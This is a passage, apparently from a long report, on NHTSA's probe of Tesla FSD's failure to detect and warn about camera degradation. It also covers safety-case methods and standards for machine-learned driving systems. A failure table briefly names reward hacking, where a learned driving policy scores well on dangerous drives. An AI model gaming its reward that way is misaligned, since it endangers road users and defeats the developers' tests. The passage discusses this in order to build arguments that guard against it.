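NHTSA's figures support one death and at least one injury. The agency lists two "injury incidents" but only one injury, and doesn't explain the difference. It may have also counted the fatal crash as an injury incident, or it may have lacked an injury count for one crash. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which draws on Reuters, counts two injury crashes besides the fatal one, while Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) counts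 one.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. The agency hasn't published how many seconds before any crash the alert came, or said which crashes involved no alert at all.

Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA writes that in each of these, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". The summary does not make clear how many crashes this describes or whether they are all among the nine. That description does not fit the fatal crash, in which the car hit a pedestrian.

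Losing track of a vehicle and never detecting it are different failures. If FSD never detected the vehicle, its view of the traffic may have looked normal, because roads are often empty. If it had been tracking a vehicle that then vanished from the middle of the lane, the disappearance was a sign that the cameras might have stopped working properly. A degradation detector could use such a sign, but it would also have to recognise vehicles that had turned off the road.

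Tesla analysed the nine crashes and concluded that its update to the degradation detection system "may have affected" three of them if it had been installed at the time. That wording does not mean the update would have prevented any of the three, and it does not explain the other six. In those crashes, the updated software might still have missed the glare or dust, or an earlier warning might have made no difference.

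NHTSA is concerned about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so it could not compare crashes before and after it.

### The seconds before a driver can take over

NHTSA has asked Tesla for the time between the first obstruction of the cameras' view and FSD switching off, broken down by the type and severity of the condition and by each version of Tesla's detection strategy since 2020. For each crash, it has also asked for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact.

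| Interval | Why it matters to the driver |
|---|---|
| From obscured view to recognition | No visibility alert can come before the software recognises the problem, so the driver may go on trusting it |
| From recognition to the decision to stay on or switch off | A system with poor information remains in control while the software decides |
| From first detection to alert | Every second of delay comes out of the driver's time to react |
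| From alert to disengagement | If it is too short, nobody may be controlling the car; if it is too long, the impaired system keeps driving |
| From last alert to crash | This is the time the driver actually had |

An invented example shows how much a second can matter. A car is travelling at 24 metres per second (86 km/h) when low sun washes out the camera image, and a stationary car is 150 metres ahead. The driver needs 2 seconds after an alert to look up, understand the danger and press the brake. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car then needs 48 metres to stop.

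If the alert comes 2 seconds after the glare begins, the car stops with 6 metres to spare. If it comes after 3 seconds, the car hits the obstacle at about 53 km/h. If it comes after 5 seconds, the car hits at full speed, because it covers the last 30 metres before the driver reaches the brake. A driver already watching the stationary car might need no alert, while one looking at a phone might need more than 2 seconds to react.

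NHTSA also asks what the car does before it hands over control. Suppose the software recognises the glare after 1 second and starts slowing the car gently, at 2 metres per second squared, but alerts the driver only after 3 seconds. The driver still takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes as before. The car now stops about 25 metres short of the obstacle instead of hitting it. Slowing down early can therefore improve safety more than a slightly faster alert, even though the alleged defect now concerns only detection and warning.

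The system may be unable to recognise some conditions at all, and NHTSA asks Tesla to list them. In those conditions, the driver's only protection is to notice the problem without a warning.

### A quieter warning

In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, so a driver looking away from the screen could miss the alert. NHTSA asks why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers' ability to recognise the need to intervene.

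Tesla may have had a good reason to use a quieter message, since it might preserve the chime for emergencies if most alerts are false alarms. To judge this, NHTSA needs to know how often the detector is right. It has asked for counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed conditions for two pieces of software that Tesla calls the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It has also asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used to train and test them.

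NHTSA also asks Tesla about updates since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the software miss more real cases. A similar trade-off was behind Uber's one-second braking delay.

Driver monitoring could make up for a weak alert if it kept the driver's eyes on the road, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the camera-based monitoring does not activate when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Drivers are most likely to wear sunglasses when the sun is low and bright, so the same glare could impair the forward cameras and leave the car unable to check the driver's gaze, unless it uses another kind of check.

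### Tesla's position

Tesla's basic defence is that FSD requires supervision. On its website, Tesla says the system "Drives for You" and adds in a footnote that it requires active supervision and does "not make the vehicle autonomous". Its manuals instruct drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. On this view, a driver who enters fog can see it and should take over without waiting for an alert.

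This is a reasonable account of what a Level 2 driver has to do, though it overlooks that the driver can see the road but usually not the camera image the software relies on. A person may see well enough through light dust or glare to keep driving when the software can no longer detect the car ahead. The driver can learn this in advance only from the software's warning.

Tesla has also made public claims that are hard to reconcile with its manuals. NHTSA lists 15 examples and asks whether each one suggests more capability than the system has. Tesla wrote on X that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about the system's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. When asked whether a driver could text while using version 14.2.1, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding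 traffic, yes".

The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for intervening. The 15 statements don't establish what those drivers believed. Digital Trends dates Musk's reply about texting to December 2025, more than a year after the first four crashes. The statements are better evidence of how later drivers might use FSD.

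Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, raised a related concern in an email that mentions statements from August 2025. She was responding to a feature that would recommend FSD when the driver might be drowsy, and objected that such drivers may be unable to supervise it continuously. If one of them switched on FSD and the cameras then failed in fog, the car would depend on a person whose inattention had prompted the recommendation.

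### Photon counting and "Radar Saves Us"

According to NHTSA, Tesla has said publicly, including on an April 2025 earnings call, that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The agency has not endorsed the claim. It has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results, a list of the cars that have the feature, and the company's view of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

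The name suggests that the software uses the camera's light measurements more directly, though NHTSA doesn't explain the method in its documents. If so, the feature could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but not detail from pixels that had already reached their maximum. Better handling of glare would not remove fog or dust. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla adjusted its degradation detector after introducing the feature. A detector trained on the old images might be less accurate on the new ones.

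During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using only cameras. NHTSA has requested the related messages, test records and safety assessments.

Electrek acknowledges that the document's contents are unknown, but argues that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches what cameras miss. That is a guess from the title, which would also fit a collection of drives in which radar on older cars detected something the cameras missed. Engineers could use such a collection to train a better degradation detector. Either document would be relevant to the dispute over cameras and radar, but nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can yet use it as evidence.

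### How strong the evidence is

The best evidence in the case concerns how the crashes happened. NHTSA, which had access to information from Tesla, describes several crashes in which visibility was poor and the driver got little or no warning. In some of them, the software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Even without a crash rate, these accounts show that this sequence can occur on public roads.

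Measuring how dangerous FSD is in glare, fog and dust requires knowing how many miles cars have driven with it in those conditions. If they had driven 50 million such miles, nine crashes would mean one per 5.6 million miles. If they had driven 500 million, the rate would be one per 56 million. NHTSA has asked Tesla for mileage by driving mode but has not published the figures. Its requests also do not separate clear weather from poor visibility, so the totals alone would not be enough to calculate the rate.

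There is no comparison group either. People also crash in fog and low sun, and some of the nine crashes might have happened to an attentive driver without FSD. A useful study would compare Teslas driven manually with Teslas using FSD, on similar roads in similar conditions. Comparing cars before and after an update could help isolate the effect of the degradation detector. NHTSA has asked for the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each relevant update.

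The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD on, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. The alleged defect could also lead to undercounting. If FSD doesn't recognise glare, its log may contain no glare warning, and a search for such warnings would miss the crash. NHTSA's 2026 definition partly addresses this by including conditions identified only after the crash.

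Outside researchers can do little to fill the gap. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three further US deaths in crashes where one of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems was reportedly on. Redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about these crashes, so they cannot simply be added to the visibility cases. Digital Trends mentions a driver's relevant but unconfirmed claim that FSD did not slow for a railway crossing in fog.

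Some press reports have described the defect with more certainty than the agency has. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported that NHTSA "found" that the system fails to warn drivers. NHTSA wrote only that the available data "raise concerns" that it does. The defect remains an allegation, and an engineering analysis can end without a recall.

Tesla's reply to the July letter was due on 12 August 2026. We know of no public version of the reply, and of no recall or closure in EA26002 by early December. InsideEVs reported that Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its entire reply confidential in a 2021 investigation of Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, so the latest answers may not become public either. We know of no independent test of FSD version 15 in glare, fog or dust.

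If NHTSA seeks a recall, an earlier one suggests that it should judge the repair by how repaired cars behave. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars because Autopilot did not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent out an update with more prominent visual alerts and additional checks. Digital Trends reports that NHTSA opened a review of the remedy in April 2024, after crashes in cars that already had it. To test a visibility update, the agency could drive repaired cars into measured glare, fog and dust on a closed track and time how long they take to warn the driver and slow down.

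## What a safety case must argue for each class of failure

NHTSA did not ask Tesla how quickly its cars recognise glare and fog until several had crashed. In a safety case, the manufacturer addresses such questions before release by setting out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The argument consists of claims, context, assumptions and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car detects pedestrians early enough to stop". The context specifies the conditions the claim covers, such as city streets with a 50 km/h limit. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving, such as that the lens is clean. Engineers break each large claim into smaller ones until they can support every one with evidence, such as test results.

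### A safety case for a camera-based detector

In 2017 the safety engineer Simon Burton and two co-authors sketched a safety case for a neural network that finds objects in camera images so that a self-driving car can avoid them. Their top claim is that the remaining risk from functional insufficiencies in the detector is acceptable. They make this claim in the context of a list of requirements. For example, the network must locate people from a given distance and to a given lateral accuracy, with set limits on misses and false alarms. The required values depend on the rest of the car and on its speed.

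The argument also depends on assumptions about which objects appear on the road and how often. The camera must be able to resolve, for example, a person 100 metres away, and the network must be capable of the task when it gets the right data. If mud covers the lens, the test results are still correct but no longer support the claim.

Burton and his co-authors then divide the top claim by the possible causes of failure, which gives five sub-goals.

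The training data must reflect the environment. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so the examples serve as the specification, and anything they omit is missing from it. A child running into the road is rare in recordings and too dangerous to stage, so engineers may have to create such scenes artificially. Evidence for this sub-goal includes the amount of data, its coverage of known critical situations and a systematic search for unknown ones.

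The detector must also keep working when conditions change after training. Vehicles and clothing change over the years, and human drivers may behave differently once automated cars are common. The car can compare the mix of objects it detects with the mix its designers assumed, and treat a large difference as a warning.

The third sub-goal is uniform behaviour in critical situations. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network confidently gives a different answer. Such failures show that a network can rely on the wrong features, though it is unclear how often they happen naturally. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, can help engineers find these features.

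The fourth sub-goal concerns differences between the computers used for training and the one in the car. The car may filter or buffer its images differently, and a defect in a training library can affect the network without leaving any error in the car's own code.

Finally, the detector must tolerate changes in the surrounding system. A manufacturer may fit a cheaper lens or mount the camera higher in another model, and the slightly different images may weaken detection without this showing up in routine tests. After an update, the new version must still safely handle every situation that the old one did, even if it is better on average.

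The sketch leaves random hardware faults, such as bit flips, and systematic failures, such as programming errors, to a separate argument. It also does not address reward, because the detector learns from labelled images. A safety case for a policy trained by reinforcement learning must also claim that the behaviour with the highest score is safe.

### From a claim to a number

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the requirement as a contract:

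for every input *i*, *A(i)* ⇒ *G(i, M(i))*.

Whenever an input *i* meets the assumptions *A*, the system's output *M(i)* must meet the guarantees *G*. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to be a guarantee, so engineers have to specify from what distance, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many frames in a row the network may get wrong before the car does something unsafe. They can also set a guarantee for the network's confidence, for example that about 80 per cent of the objects it reports with a confidence of 0.8 are real.

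Because nobody can check every possible input, the standard ISO 21448 calls for a quantitative acceptance criterion. Burton expresses this as a minimum probability *AC* that the output meets the guarantees, with each input weighted by how often it occurs on the road. In practice, engineers measure the share of test inputs that fail, λ, and check that 1 − λ is greater than *AC*.

With this substitution, a detector can pass when it should fail. Suppose a detector must find 99.5 per cent of pedestrians, and a team tests it on 10,000 encounters, only 100 of them at night. It misses 0.1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 5 per cent at night, or about 15 in all. The measured failure rate is 0.15 per cent, so the detector passes. If a fifth of real encounters happen at night, the true failure rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.08 per cent, and the detector should have failed. Burton points out that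 the true distribution of inputs can never be fully known for a task as complex as driving.

He therefore combines measured failure rates with evidence about how failures arise. In this example, the network is weak in the dark because its training data has too few night scenes. When a person in a dark coat appears, the network misses them, and the error becomes dangerous if no later check compensates for it. Engineers can intervene at each step, for example by adding night scenes or comparing the output with radar, and then measure how much each change helps. If the argument is still not convincing, they may have to restrict where and when the car drives.

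Burton also wrote this framework for supervised learning, although he expects that others could adapt it to reinforcement learning. He leaves faults in the computer to existing functional safety standards.

### Claims for each class of failure

The table extends the method to the failures in the earlier sections.

| Failure | Claim | Suitable evidence | How the argument typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
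| Reward hacking | Dangerous drives score lower than safe ones | Rewards for matched pairs of drives; closed-loop tests that measure outcomes the reward leaves out | The test uses the same score as the training |
| Blind spot in rewards or labels | Training penalises hazards that the car's own sensors miss | Independent sensors on a sample of drives; track tests with measured positions | The second source has the same blind spot |
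| Driving without looking | The policy responds to what the sensors show | Closed-loop tests; comparison with a blind driver | Open-loop scores take the place of driving tests |
| Weak detection | Misses stay below the limit in every critical situation | Separate results for night, children, partly hidden people and so on | A good average hides a bad group |
| Degraded sensor | The car drives safely on the data it still has | Real and artificial damage in closed loop | The artificial damage is milder than the real kind |
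| Undetected degradation | The car recognises the loss in time to slow down or stop | Timed tests in measured glare, fog and dirt | Logs contain only the episodes the monitor recognised |
| Silent bit flip | Harmful errors stay within the chip's share of the FIT limit | Beam tests; injection of realistic faults | The tests inject only single flips |
| Computer crash or freeze | The car can stop safely without its main computer | Power cuts and freezes during track tests | The backup shares a power supply or software |
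| Programming error | The software copes with late, missing and conflicting data | Code review; tests of the whole car | Each program passes only its own tests |
| Faulty update | No situation that was safe becomes dangerous | Scene-by-scene replay; gradual release | The total improves while a rare scene gets worse |
| Driver does not take over | The warning leaves an ordinary driver enough time | Timed trials with inattentive drivers | The trials use alert professionals |

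These claims depend on one another. An argument about bit flips may rely on tracking software to smooth over a single bad frame. If the developer replaces the modular system with an end-to-end network that has no separate tracker, the old fault-injection results no longer apply, even if the chip is the same.

### An argument about camera degradation

A hypothetical driverless shuttle runs on city streets at up to 50 km/h. It has a forward camera, a monitor that checks for glare, dirt and fog, and a radar that can trigger emergency braking.

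The top claim is that camera degradation will cause a collision at most once in 10 million hours of driving. Its context defines a dangerously degraded camera as one that cannot detect an adult in a dark coat 30 metres ahead. The shuttle needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared. The argument assumes that the road is not icy and that staff clean and align the camera every night. The argument has five sub-claims.

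1. Dangerous degradation begins no more than once in 100 hours. The evidence is a year of driving on the same routes with a survey vehicle that carries better sensors.
2. The monitor misses no more than one episode in 100. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers need about 300 separate episodes without a miss.
3. When the monitor does recognise an episode, the shuttle is driving too fast for its remaining view for no more than 2.1 seconds. If sudden glare cuts the view to 15 metres, the highest safe speed is 39 km/h. Recognition takes 1 second, and slowing down at 3 metres per second squared takes another 1.1. The evidence is timed track tests.
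4. Something that the shuttle has to brake for appears in no more than one episode in 50. The evidence is a count from roadside cameras.
5. The radar prevents the collision in nine out of ten such cases. The evidence is track tests with dummies and a covered camera.

For the episodes that the monitor misses, the collision rate is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 5 million hours. If an episode lasts five minutes on average and always begins suddenly, 2.1 seconds is 0.7 per cent of it, so the recognised episodes add one collision in about 7 million hours. The combined rate is one in about 2.9 million hours, more than three times the target rate.

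A better monitor alone could not meet the target, because the risk from the delay already exceeds it. The operator could speed up the response or keep the shuttle off the road when the sun is low. If low sun causes three-quarters of the episodes, keeping the shuttle off the road at those times reduces the rate to about one in 12 million hours, which is low enough for the argument to succeed.

A reviewer should still challenge this argument. If the team had estimated the number of episodes from the monitor's logs, sub-claim 1 would be circular, because the logs omit the episodes that the monitor missed. Three hundred images from one sunset count as a single episode. Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if each one holds under the conditions that the previous ones describe. Low sun often coincides with rush hour, when more people are crossing. If someone steps out in one episode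 in 10 instead of one in 50, the collision rate is five times as high.

### What the standards cover

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, including random hardware faults and systematic errors in hardware and software. It does not adequately address a detector that runs as built but misses a pedestrian. Its software methods, such as reviewing code and checking which lines of code the tests run, reveal little about a trained network.

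ISO 21448 fills much of this gap by covering functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. It requires acceptance criteria with validation targets, which are measurable results that show whether the system meets the criteria. It leaves malfunctions to ISO 26262 and gives limited guidance on how to train or test a network.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers the whole life cycle of a learned component, including its data, and calls for an assurance argument. It supplements the two older standards and does not set a universal passing threshold for networks.

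UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it was not designed for Level 2 systems. It requires a safety case for the complete vehicle, with independent assessment and measurements in service. It lists many hazards that the case should address but lets developers choose their own methods and limits.

AMLAS, a narrower method from the University of York, guides engineers through the argument for one learned component, from safety requirements and data to training, verification and deployment. It requires a safety analysis of the whole vehicle as input. The original version was written for supervised learning, so a developer who uses reinforcement learning has to construct much of the argument about reward without a template.

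### Which rules require a safety case

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* identifies them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which cover Levels 3 to 5. The two regulations fall under separate treaties because some countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

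Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft technical regulation. Manufacturers must also operate an audited safety management system, define the operational design domain, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and report safety problems after release. The draft set no numerical performance limits. UN session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on management, the safety case and monitoring.

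The framework requires the system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Consumer Reports (2026) objects that this comparison is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. According to Bennett Jones, the framework also rules out systems that rely on modifying themselves as they drive. This rule does not remove exploits that a system learned before release.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), it was expected to take effect in about a month. But a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and more than a fifth of them would have to do so to block it. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official told AFP he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

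The United States voted for the rules, but its vote does not change American law. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says the agency began work on its own performance requirements in March 2026. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Smart Cities Dive reports that an earlier draft allowed manufacturers to certify their own safety cases. A House subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee in February by 12 votes to 11, The Trucker reports.

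The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* is binding and already requires applicants to describe a safety case that covers functional safety, safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and operations. These areas include most of the failures in the table, though the first part of the rule does not mention reward. To change its permitted operating conditions, a company must submit an updated case, and a car maker must normally drive at least 25,000 more test miles.

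The European Union has had type-approval rules for automated driving for several years. They provide for a safety management system and for criteria to assess the manufacturer's "safety concept", which serves a similar purpose to a safety case. China's representative told the UN working group that China was preparing a national rule based on the UN text, with more detailed provisions.

The UN rules do not apply to Level 2 systems, so they would not require a safety case for Tesla's supervised system. Yet the alleged defect in that system's degradation warnings is the kind of problem a safety case should address.

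### How far road testing can go

A manufacturer might hope to avoid these arguments by driving until the safety record speaks for itself. Suppose a fleet has λ deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e<sup>−λn</sup>. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US average in 2013, the fleet must drive far enough for this chance to fall to 5 per cent at that rate:

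*n* = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles.

There must be no deaths in those miles. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Deaths count regardless of who caused the crash, because the national average counts them that way too.

Waymo reported more than 200 million driverless miles in 2026. Even without a death, 200 million miles would only establish a death rate below about 1.5 per 100 million miles. A fleet whose true death rate was 20 per cent below the human rate of 1.09 would need to drive roughly five or six billion miles before the difference became statistically clear.

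California's minimum is far smaller. Before driverless commercial service, a company must test its cars for at least 100,000 miles, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that half of these miles are driven with a safety driver and half without. Driving 100,000 miles without a death is compatible with a death rate 2,700 times the human average. This testing can expose a plainly unready system, but nearly all evidence about rare crashes has to come from elsewhere.

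Waymo's miles also come from many software versions and a limited set of cities. A developer who adds these miles together assumes that no later version is worse and that the next city resembles the previous ones. The school-bus fault appeared after an update, when Waymo had already driven many millions of miles.

A fleet can measure the rate of less severe crashes sooner because they happen more often. If injuries occur once per million miles, a few tens of millions of miles are enough to measure their rate. But a car could have fewer minor collisions and still fail in rare, deadly situations, such as when a pedestrian is on an unlit fast road. A manufacturer who uses injuries as evidence about deaths has to argue that the two have similar causes.

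### Causes that defeat redundancy

Many safety cases rely on a backup. Suppose a car has two computers, each of which fails once in a million hours, or at 1,000 FIT. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in a trillion, or 0.001 FIT. If 2 per cent of failures affect both computers at once, the rate at which both fail rises to 20 FIT, which is about 20,000 times as high and twice the limit for the most critical functions.

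Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause makes redundant components fail together. Two computers may share a power supply, a cooling circuit or a faulty update. Two networks with different designs may both miss a pedestrian because they were trained on the same incomplete labels. In a car with a planner and a separate checker, an error in a shared map can cause errors in both.

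Using different kinds of parts makes backups less likely to fail together if the parts are vulnerable to different faults. A second processor of the same type protects against a random bit flip but not against a design defect in the chip. Radar still works when glare blinds a camera, but the same layer of slush may cover both. A safety case should therefore name each shared cause of failure and give evidence about it, instead of citing the number of backups.

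A second sensor can also lose much of its benefit when the same cause affects both sensors, as in the earlier example of a camera and radar in heavy spray. Engineers cannot tell from the car's logs how often this happens, because a pedestrian whom both sensors missed appears in neither record. They need an independent source of data.

A proposal from June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to describe how their system responds to failures, including by fallback, redundancy and diversity, and to document the limits of each simulation tool. Documenting those limits could help a reviewer find a common cause in the testing itself, since a simulator that leaves out slush will overestimate how well both sensors perform.

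### Does a safety case invite confirmation bias?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to find the evidence they want. The British inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which killed 14 people in 2006, supports her concern. It found that those involved in the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork.

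The same bias can enter through small decisions about data. Suppose the shuttle's monitor missed 5 of 305 episodes and the team excluded those five as unrepresentative. The team could then claim a miss rate below 1 per cent from the remaining 300 episodes, whereas all 305 would support only a claim that the rate is below about 3.4 per cent. This could happen without dishonesty, because each exclusion might have a plausible reason.

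One response is to include counter-arguments in the safety case. Beside the claim about the monitor, the team would note that the monitor has not been tested with a uniform film of dirt on the sensor, and the objection would stay open until someone ran that test. This makes weak points visible, but a team can record only the doubts it thinks of, and it may close them too easily.

Independent reviewers are more likely to raise objections that the developer missed. Consumer Reports warns that without them, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". California's rule allows the department to involve outside experts in its review but does not require it. Reviewers need access to the failed tests and excluded data, enough time to examine them, and the power to refuse approval. Otherwise they will mostly check whether the document is complete.

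In-service monitoring tests the safety case's claims against events the developer did not choose. The shuttle's safety case predicts one missed episode in 10,000 hours, so a fleet of 1,000 shuttles that each drive ten hours a day should have about seven a week. If survey vehicles following a sample of the fleet find a rate equivalent to 30 a week across the fleet, the claim is wrong, and the operator can restrict the service before anyone is hurt. Consumer Reports wants companies to report mileage as well as crashes to make such comparisons possible.

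Fixed tests would leave developers less room than a safety case does to choose favourable evidence. But a developer can tune a car to pass a known test, and no list of tests can cover every situation on an open road. Regulators can require a full safety case and then run their own tests, which the developer has not seen, first checking the assumptions that would be most dangerous if false.
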